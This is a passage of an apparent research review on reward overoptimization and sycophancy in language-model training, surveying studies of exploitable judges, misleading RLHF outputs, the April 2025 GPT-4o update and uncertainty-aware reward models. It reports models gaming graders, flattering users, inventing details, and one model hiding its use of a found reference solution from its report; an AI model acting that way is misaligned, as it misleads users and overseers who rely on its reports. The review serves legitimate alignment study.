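A judge's error rate does not determine which bad habits a model will learn from it. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained one judge based on Qwen3 and another based on Llama 3.2. Both agreed with the gold measure, the average score of two larger reward models, on 79.8% of new comparisons. The researchers then trained a small Qwen model and a small Llama model against each judge, with a KL penalty.

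After 600 steps, the gold score had risen less than the judge's score in every case. Depending on the judge, the gold score's gain was 41% or 43% smaller than the judge's for the Qwen model, and 61% or 66% smaller for the Llama model. The gold score levelled off and fell at most 0.1 standard deviations below its peak.

An unmatched share is not harmful in itself, since independent Gaussian errors also produce one while quality keeps rising. But in one of these runs the share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so later gains contained less and less real improvement.

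The two judges left similar shares unmatched, but the models learned very different habits from them. The researchers asked each model ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws, towns and companies that do not exist.

| Language model and judge | Correct answers to factual questions | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
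| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained with Qwen judge | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained with Llama judge | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained with Qwen judge | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, trained with Llama judge | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither judge could check facts. The Qwen judge preferred confident details to honest uncertainty, so models trained with it almost always made something up. The Llama judge preferred signs of diligence, and models trained with it tended to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one.

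Both judges gave replies about the same score whether or not the reply accepted a user's wrong suggestion, although the gold score was much lower for replies that did. The models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions barely changed, as expected under exact conditioning.

More training data made the judges harder to exploit. With best-of-64, the average unmatched share fell from 42% for judges trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% for those trained on 80,000.

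### Graders that approve empty answers

Language models often grade answers by comparing them with a reference solution. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such graders approve replies with no content, such as a blank space, a single punctuation mark or a stock phrase that introduces a solution. They tried ten such replies on five sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. On average, GPT-4o approved 15% of them, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and o1 6%, compared with 67% for Qwen2.5-72B and 81% for Llama 3 70B. These models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current graders.

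Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem, because empty answers are so rare in ordinary samples that mistakes about them hardly affect the average. On real answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 versus 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The usual ways of making a grader more careful did not reliably help. Asking the grader to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's approval rate from 67% to 51%, but raised that of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 40%. Hiding the question from Qwen2.5-72B eliminated its mistakes on grade-school mathematics but reduced them only from 62% to 50% on one set of general reasoning questions. Retraining a grader on examples of empty openings brought its approval rate close to zero.

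Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness when a training run against Qwen2.5-72B collapsed and the model began to write only short openings. The grader's mistakes made the collapse possible, but, as in the "python" experiment by Egashira and colleagues, exact conditioning might not have produced a collapse. The result therefore does not separate the damage caused by the likelihood from the damage caused by imperfect training.

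### A score that ignores the answer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used an answer key as the gold measure, which does not share a judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, using a simple formula instead of a learned judge. The formula rewarded citations, legal terms and length, regardless of whether the answer was right.

On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7% after training. The average reply went from 0.06 to 0.61 citations, from 0.09 to 1.08 legal terms, and from 107 to 193 words. The entire drop in accuracy came from a fall in the share of replies with a properly formatted answer, from 90% to 11%. Of the roughly 35 questions it still answered, the model got 66% right, compared with 56% of those it answered before training. This sample is too small to show an improvement, and on a separate set of 84 questions the model answered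 only five and got one right.

Part of the cause was a limit of 256 tokens (words or word fragments) per reply. The model was told to give its answer at the end, but the formula rewarded length even beyond what the limit allowed. By the end of training, replies used all 256 tokens, and many were presumably cut off before the answer. Exact conditioning on this score could have had a similar effect, because the original model's longest replies would also have been the most likely to be cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. Testing it with a higher limit would help settle this.

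The study had only one training run, and its formula was far cruder than a learned judge. It shows that a model can come to look more like a lawyer while becoming less useful, but not how often learned judges cause this. Its citation check is also relevant to learned judges, because only a search of a case database can establish whether a citation is real. All twelve case names that the researchers extracted from one set of the trained model's replies passed an automatic test of their form, although one, "Bowers v. Hardy", looks like a garbled version of a real case.

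### Changing the weights, the selection or the prompt

Developers can optimize against a score without reinforcement learning by selecting among outputs, or by repeatedly rewriting a model's instructions and keeping the versions that score best. Wahi compares these methods with training in an example with five possible outputs, where the base model's average true quality is 0.31. The example represents training as an exponential tilt and prompt changes as a more restricted way of shifting probability.

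In one version, the judge overrates two rare, low-quality outputs. Quality under the tilt rises to 0.67, then drops to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. Best-of-n peaks at 0.68 when n = 8, then declines towards 0.10. The stand-in for prompts ends at 0.60 because it cannot concentrate entirely on the worst of the overrated outputs. In another version, the judge overrates a worthless output that the base model already produces half the time. The tilt and best-of-n lower quality from the start, and the stand-in for prompts lowers it to 0.04.

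A restricted method is therefore not automatically safer. The example uses no real language models, so it cannot show which method is most dangerous in practice.

Wahi also cites a real case of prompt optimization in which a revised prompt adopted vocabulary the judge favoured. This raised the judge's approval of a system's explanations from 23% to 80%, but the system became no more precise at its intended task of finding defects.

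Wang, Du and colleagues partly compared training with selection, using real models. When they trained the Qwen model against the Qwen judge, extra formatting came to account for 35% of the judge's unmatched gain. Choosing among up to 256 outputs from the original model produced no such effect. Testing a judge with best-of-n can therefore miss errors that a model learns to exploit through longer training.

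### When the gold measure is another judge

In their experiments with learned judges, Gao and colleagues, Khalaf and colleagues, and Wang, Du and colleagues also used the gold models to label the judges' training data. These experiments measure how well a judge copies the source of its labels, without testing whether that source is right. For this reason, Gao and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on overoptimization, and they expect the underestimate to grow as the judge approaches the gold model in size.

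In the contract example, if the gold model cannot look up court cases either, both scores will rise as the confident wrong answer becomes more common, and the experiment will show an improvement.

Adding judges from other model families helps only if they make different mistakes. Wang, Du and colleagues found that their two gold models agreed on 91% of comparisons, and that two judges from an unrelated family agreed with the gold measure on about 86%. This agreement makes it less likely that the results depend on the peculiarities of one model. But all four judges learned from text, and may have learned the same preference for answers that merely sound right.

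People can be fooled in the same way. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't.

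## Experiments with human judges and observations of released systems

If people judged every output themselves, the mistakes a reward model makes in imitating human judgments would disappear, but people's own mistakes would remain. A reward model that closely matched human judgments would reproduce those mistakes too.

### Agreement as a reason for approval

Sycophancy in language models means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a mistaken user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. These assistants are now old, but the researchers also examined the human preferences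 used to train such models.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of people's choices on new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of approval, although truthfulness also made approval more likely. No single feature changed the chance that people preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points.

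Even an effect of that size matters under strong optimization. Suppose agreeing with the user raises an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal answer from 50% to 56%. Its odds of winning are then 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Fine-tuning multiplies the agreeable answer's probability relative to the other's by 1.27 at β = 1, and by about 11 at β = 0.1.

Sharma and colleagues also tested judges directly on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time.

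Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also tended to prefer the corrections that came with explanations, but they did so less reliably when the misconceptions were harder. They were judging replies to somebody else, so a wish to be flattered cannot explain their choices.

The agreeable replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used an earlier reward model to choose each one from 4,096 candidates. The 95% therefore describes the kind of output that strong optimization finds and is not an error rate for ordinary outputs.

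Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 ordinary answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Some kinds increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but sycophancy was already present when that training began.

One test helps separate the prior from the likelihood. The researchers instructed a model to write sycophantic replies, sampled 4,096 for each misconception and had a judge pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, about 25% of the replies a perfect judge picked were still sycophantic, presumably because no sampled reply corrected the user. When Claude 2's reward model was the judge, the figure was about 75%. The 50-point difference is due to the reward model, which scored sycophantic replies above truthful ones in the same sample.

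### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training against a human-like judge makes people easier to fool, which the results above do not establish. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed every official test.

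For the reading task, the researchers trained the model separately against two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This imitated people in a pilot study, who had checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. Passing the two tests correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

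People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, task-specific judge | Reading, general judge | Programming |
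|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| People's error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row compares outputs only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

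Roughly half of the reading answers were correct, so the error rate could reach 58.5% only if people approved wrong answers more often than correct ones. The likelihood ratio of a person's approval had therefore fallen below 1, as it does after several favourable verdicts in the three-group example.

The raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One wrong program passed all of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent.

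Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward, which amounts to conditioning on G instead of J. Correctness improved, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This is good evidence that the imperfect judge, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the wrong outputs more convincing.

### A flaw in the reading experiment

The reading results are weaker than they first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found that the training code cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages at all. In reruns of the original setup, the trained models chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever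 the question.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the whole passage to both the reward model and the language model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

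They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings. The programming experiment had milder problems. About a third of the prompts were cut short, and the 384-token output limit may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward model's limited information was deliberate, because real raters often cannot check long documents either. The original paper did not mention this.

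Both sides have a point. A judge that never sees the passage can reward little except plausibility, much like the judge in the contract example that cannot look up a court case. Such judges exist, and the experiment shows that training against one can produce answers that mislead even people who have the passage, though these people had only three minutes. But the rerun suggests that a judge with access to the evidence can reward correct answers enough for training to improve accuracy. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they consider the reported effects much too large to represent standard RLHF, which seems right for the reading task.

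### How many persuasive outputs a model can supply

The prior protects against a fallible judge only while persuasive bad outputs are rare. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about how easily current models can write persuasive text when asked. In its main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again.

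Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. After two four-hour coaching sessions in which they could practise against the AI, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In a separate experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. A conversation with an AI system raised the average donation to a children's charity by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

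Much of the AI systems' advantage apparently came from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups tested, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

Listeners were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. If people like these judged outputs for training, false claims would do little to reduce an output's chance of approval.

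The researchers prompted released models to persuade and did not train any model on listeners' reactions, so the study does not test reward training. It also does not measure how often a base model writes persuasive bad outputs, because these models had already been fine-tuned and were following instructions to persuade. A listener who changes their mind about a policy has not necessarily made a mistake. The results do show that current models can easily write persuasive text, so developers cannot assume that optimization will fail to find it.

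The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But the decline would do little to protect training if developers collect verdicts as soon as people have read the outputs.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's training of GPT-4o, a model in the widely used product ChatGPT, went too far towards approval in an update released in late April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

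According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several that OpenAI already used in training. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift.

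The exponential tilt shows how this could happen. Adding weighted scores multiplies the corresponding likelihoods, each raised to the power of its weight. Suppose, in an invented example, that the main signal scores an honest reply 2 points above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering reply 1 point ahead. With equal weights of 0.5 and β = 0.1, training multiplies the honest reply's probability relative to the flattering one's by about 150. If the weights shift to 0.3 and 0.7, training instead multiplies the flattering reply's probability relative to the honest one's by about 2.7. A new signal can therefore reverse the outcome even if the old signal's scores don't change.

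OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

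The user trial was a poor gold measure because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to training. The testers' unease was a less precise measure, but it was more independent of that feedback.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and then restored the previous version of the model. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to give more weight to expert testers, and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user metrics look good. The promised measures mainly improve detection. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training techniques.

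It is hard to say how much of the flattery came from the new reward. Fortune (2025) reported that the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI named several contributing changes, but its account gives no rates of flattery for the base model or for a version of the update without the user ratings, so outsiders cannot separate the prior's contribution from the likelihood's.

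Wen and colleagues had answer keys and could compare the same model before and after training, but their raters made short judgments with only a small bonus at stake. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and many asked it for deeply personal advice, which has no answer key. The ChatGPT incident is therefore better evidence that the problem matters in practice than it is evidence of the cause.

Some developers publish their models at several stages of training, which allows a cleaner comparison. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families, from base models to final releases. Base models rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training sometimes did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these further-trained versions abandoned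 firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

This makes it unlikely that the habit simply comes from the base model. It does not show that rewards cause the habit, because the further training also included supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Such tests also provide little evidence of what users think of the replies. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive it.

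### Models that consider their grader

Developers have recently begun to look for signs that a model is trying to satisfy its grader instead of doing the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, includes a study of coding tasks used in training. The researchers sampled 50 points in each transcript and used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short written descriptions. They distinguished cases in which the model only registered that a grader existed from cases in which it considered how the grader would interpret its actions.

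Both kinds were more common in training tasks that Anthropic had classed as having a high risk of grader exploitation, and they became more common there as training progressed. The model's visible text almost never mentioned them. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, so the researchers checked its results against a second measure of internal activity, which gave similar results.

The researchers then suppressed the model's internal activity associated with being graded. The model less often presented minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward also fell, but the content of its solutions changed little. Anthropic considers the effects superficial and no cause for concern about the model's alignment. The study used a different version of the model from the one released.

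The suppression experiment shows that this model's habits of presentation depended partly on a representation of a grader. A plain exponential tilt could produce the same habits without such a representation, because the grader scored them highly. The dependence on a grader representation is closer to the worry of Hubinger and colleagues that training may produce a system that pursues reward, although habits of presentation are weak evidence of a general goal.

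Awareness of a grader was much less common in transcripts from Anthropic's own everyday use of the model. When the researchers made training prompts look more like everyday use, the rewarded habits became rarer and the reward fell, but awareness of the grader decreased only modestly. Other features of the training prompts must therefore also affect these habits. A model may learn to satisfy a judge mainly on prompts that resemble its training, and tests on such prompts could misrepresent how it behaves elsewhere.

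In one transcript, the model found the reference solution to a coding task in the project's history and used it. The task did not forbid this, but the model's final report did not mention it. According to the tool's description, the model reasoned that its work needed to look like good engineering practice and not like an attempt to match the grader. A user who read only the report would have had no reason to doubt where the solution came from.

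OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It uses "oversight gaming" only when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation was meant to measure. OpenAI looks for both in the model's written reasoning, a method that probably misses many cases. In Anthropic's study, a monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the tool that examined internal activity. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

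## Changing the likelihood: uncertainty about the judge and new labels

Training normally treats every score as certain, although a judge may have good grounds for one score and almost none for another. Developers can estimate how uncertain each score is and let the likelihood depend on that estimate, which helps only if the estimated uncertainty is large where the judge is wrong. They can also collect new labels to correct the scores, but the labels have to measure what developers want.

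### When doubt makes an output more likely

In a variant of the contract example, suppose a judge with access to a case database would score the correct answer A at 1. It would score the confident answer B at 3 if the court case B cites exists and at −1 if it doesn't. The judge used in training has no database and treats both possibilities as equally likely, so B's expected score is 1, the same as A's.

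Bayes' rule averages the likelihood over anything unknown. At β = 1, the exponential likelihood of B is exp(3), or about 20.1, if the case exists and exp(−1), or about 0.37, if it doesn't. The average is 10.2. A's likelihood is exp(1), or about 2.7. Training therefore multiplies B's probability by almost four times as much as A's, only because B's score is less certain. The exponential function curves upwards, so a possible gain in score raises the average more than an equally large possible loss lowers it.

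Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work this out for any uncertain reward. Averaging exp(r/β) over the possible rewards has the same effect as training on a certain reward of

β log E[exp(r/β)]

This effective reward is never lower than the average reward. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward equals μ + σ²/(2β). Greater uncertainty about an output's reward therefore raises its effective reward, and this effect grows as optimization gets stronger (smaller β).

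As Hahami and colleagues note, this is the right way to use an uncertain reward if the exponential likelihood is correct. A different likelihood can reverse the result. For example, we could condition on the informed judge preferring the output to a reference answer with a score of 0. The probability of that event is a logistic (sigmoid) function of the output's score, as in the log-sigmoid transformation. B would beat the reference with probability 0.95 if the case exists and 0.27 if it doesn't, an average of 0.61. A would beat it with probability 0.73. Doubt now counts against B because the logistic function levels off at high scores, so a higher score adds little to B's probability of winning.

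For outputs that score below the reference answer, the logistic function curves upwards, so uncertainty about the score helps them again. An output known to score −1 wins with probability 0.27, while one whose score is equally likely to be −3 or 1 wins with probability 0.39. This is reasonable, since an output that would probably lose has a better chance if its score is uncertain.

Harder optimization also brings the advantage back. At β = 0.25, the target corresponds to four approvals. Four informed judges would all prefer B with probability 0.82 if the case exists and 0.005 if it doesn't. The average is 0.41, compared with 0.29 for A. Four real approvals from informed judges would be excellent evidence that the case exists, but B gains here even though nobody has asked any informed judges.

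### Pessimistic rules

To discourage a language model from exploiting uncertain scores, developers can use a worst-case rule. Hahami and colleagues derive one by imagining an adversary who may replace the believed distribution of rewards with a less favourable one, but who pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The effective reward becomes

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

which equals μ − σ²/(2β) in the Gaussian case. Doubt now lowers the reward by exactly as much as it raised it before. For answer B at β = 1, the adversary moves 98% of the probability to the score of −1, and the effective reward is −0.33. Averaging the exponential likelihood gave 2.33, which is equally far from the mean of 1.

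Bayes' rule takes the ordinary average of the likelihoods 20.1 and 0.37, whereas the worst-case rule takes their harmonic mean, 0.72, which depends mostly on the smaller number. The worst-case rule is therefore not an exact Bayesian update on the believed rewards. It is deliberately cautious because optimization tends to find outputs whose scores are too high.

The table shows the result of applying each rule to the three answers. The base probabilities are the original 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, and the off-topic answer C has a score of 0 with no uncertainty.

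| Treatment of the doubt about B | Likelihood of A | Likelihood of B | Updated probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the mean score, β = 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.12 |
| Average the exponential, β = 1 | 2.7 | 10.2 | 0.35 |
| Worst-case rule, β = 1 | 2.7 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Average the sigmoid, one verdict | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Average the sigmoid, four verdicts | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Developers often estimate the uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately for the same task. If the models disagree about an output, its score is uncertain. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus the variance times a constant λ.

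Hahami and colleagues show that all three follow from the worst-case formula. When β is very large, the adversary can barely change the distribution, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the formula gives the lowest score. If the uncertainty is Gaussian, the formula gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), so λ needs no separate tuning. They use the same β for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the language model, but acknowledge that the two need not be equal.

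The variance penalty can be too large when the uncertainty is not Gaussian. For answer B at β = 0.5, the penalty of 4 lowers the effective reward to −3, although the lowest possible score is −1. The exact formula gives −0.65. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also unreliable, with a typical error of about 71% for five models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalty as a default for small ensembles, because estimates of the distribution's finer details would be even less reliable.

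Another practical problem is that the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. If one reward model scores every output for a prompt 5 points lower than the others, the lowest-score rule will use only that model's scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by adding a term to the training objective that keeps each pair of scores centred near zero.

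### What ensembles catch and what they miss

Coste and colleagues used the same design as Gao and colleagues, but in some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models of 44 million parameters each, trained on the same data with different random seeds.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, the lowest-score rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

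The gold model had also supplied the labels, so these results could not reveal the gold model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained a T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. Within each size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. Yet two reward models with different pretraining ranked different outputs first among the same 16 more than half the time.

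This variety made ensembles useful. In best-of-n selection, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose members had different pretraining reached 90%.

But reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all members of the ensemble shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contradict its source.

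A simple model shows why adding more members doesn't solve this. Suppose each reward model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of the ensemble's mean score then has variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

where K is the number of members. If ρ is 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 60% of the original, and no number of members can reduce it below 50%. The disagreement between members reflects only the part of the error that they don't share, so a variance penalty cannot detect the rest.

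Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for outputs that are hard to classify but underestimate it for outputs far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Optimization can push a language model towards those outputs.

Their evaluation gave another sign of shared errors. Judgments from PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the reward training data, showed more overoptimization after reinforcement learning than scores from the larger reward model, which had been trained on the same data as the ensembles.

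### Bayesian reward models

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) derives uncertainty estimates from a single trained reward model instead of an ensemble. The method estimates how much the model's weights could change while still fitting the data about as well, and how much each output's score would change as a result. A score that would change a lot is uncertain, and the method subtracts a penalty for that uncertainty.

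They tested the method with best-of-n on 1,000 prompts, drawing 12,500 responses for each. The penalty reduced the decline in the gold score at large n. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than a single reward model, and combining the two methods worked best.

The paper illustrates overoptimization with a reply that repeats phrases such as "ensure quality and quality" for many lines. The training judge scored it 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9. Text like this looks nothing like the training data, so a good uncertainty estimate may well flag it. A fluent legal answer with an invented citation looks much more like ordinary data, so the reward model may score it with low estimated uncertainty.

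Developers have also looked for ensembles that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several in which the members share one large network and differ only in small added parts. In one test, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three small output layers on a shared network and found less overoptimization than with a single reward model. But the results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of such ensembles are more likely to make the same mistakes, because they share their pretraining.

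Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a reward model to estimate the probability that one output beats another and the uncertainty in that probability. The training objective penalizes departures from a uniform prior, under which every probability is equally likely. With the penalty at its standard Bayesian strength, the best estimate after one observed comparison is that the winner would win again with probability 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1.

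The penalty thus guards against the infinite scores that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warned about. Hong and colleagues describe their theorem as a guarantee against overoptimization of the reward model. They use "overoptimization" to mean preference probabilities that approach 1, and the theorem does not guarantee that the preferred output is good.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to models that estimate the chance that an unfinished solution will lead to a correct answer. These models often learn from continuations written by a strong language model, and then overestimate a weaker one's chances. The method first gives more weight to ensemble members that predict held-out results well. It then multiplies each member's weight by exp(−r/β), where r is the score that member gives and β sets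 the strength of this step. The adversary in Hahami and colleagues' derivation applies the same exponential reweighting.

On four sets of questions with images, the average calibration error fell from 0.257 with a standard model to 0.186. Choosing the best of 16 answers gave 56.5% accuracy, compared with 55.0% with the standard model and 51.8% without selection. Removing the pessimistic step lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, about as much as results varied between training runs. Pessimism suits this problem because the researchers already knew the scores were usually too high. Selection among 16 answers is too mild to show how well the method would work under strong optimization.

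### What a variance penalty assumes

Hahami and colleagues use formulas that depend on an accurate distribution of possible rewards. They point out that ordinary Bradley–Terry training makes an accurate distribution less likely, because its labels don't record how strong each preference was. They suggest keeping the degree of preference in the data and training with a measure that rewards accurate probabilities.

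The distribution over an output's true quality needs the right mean as well as the right variance. Suppose true quality and the judge's error are independent and Gaussian with mean 0, with variances of 1 and 4. An output with a raw score of 10 then has an expected quality of only 2. Subtracting a penalty of σ²/(2β) from the raw score at β = 1 gives 8, which is still far too high. Applying the worst-case formula to the correct distribution, with mean 2 and variance 0.8, gives 1.6. If every output's score is equally uncertain, the penalty lowers all the scores by the same amount and has no effect on training.

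If the estimated average quality were accurate at every level, the earlier calibration result would apply, and optimizing the estimate could not reduce quality even without a penalty. Pessimism is useful because the available estimates are less accurate than that, but it protects only against errors that show up as disagreement between them. If none of the reward models in an ensemble can look up court cases and all of them reward confident citations, they will all give answer B a similarly high score, and the penalty will be close to zero.

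### Choosing which outputs to label

Labels from someone who can check the case could correct the judge, but they are expensive. A developer may be able to pay a lawyer or a physician to review only a few outputs and must decide which ones. A random sample of the base model's outputs is unlikely to reveal rare mistakes. If one output in 1,000 is bad but persuasive, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of containing any.

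Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, derive a rule for choosing the sample. Let h be the true reward and r the judge's score after the new labels have corrected it. The regret is how much worse the model trained on r performs than one trained on h, counting both true reward and the KL penalty. They prove that

regret ≤ C × Var(h − r) / (2β)

where the variance measures the remaining error under the distribution from which the developer draws outputs for labelling. The coverage factor C compares that distribution with the models that training could produce. It is the largest factor by which any model between the one trained on r and the one trained on h makes an output more likely than the labelling distribution does.

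The proof first shows that the regret is β times the KL divergence between the model trained on r and the one trained on h. This divergence depends on the variance of the error h − r under the models between these two. None of those models makes any output more than C times as likely as the labelling distribution does, so the variance under them is at most C times the variance under the labelling distribution.

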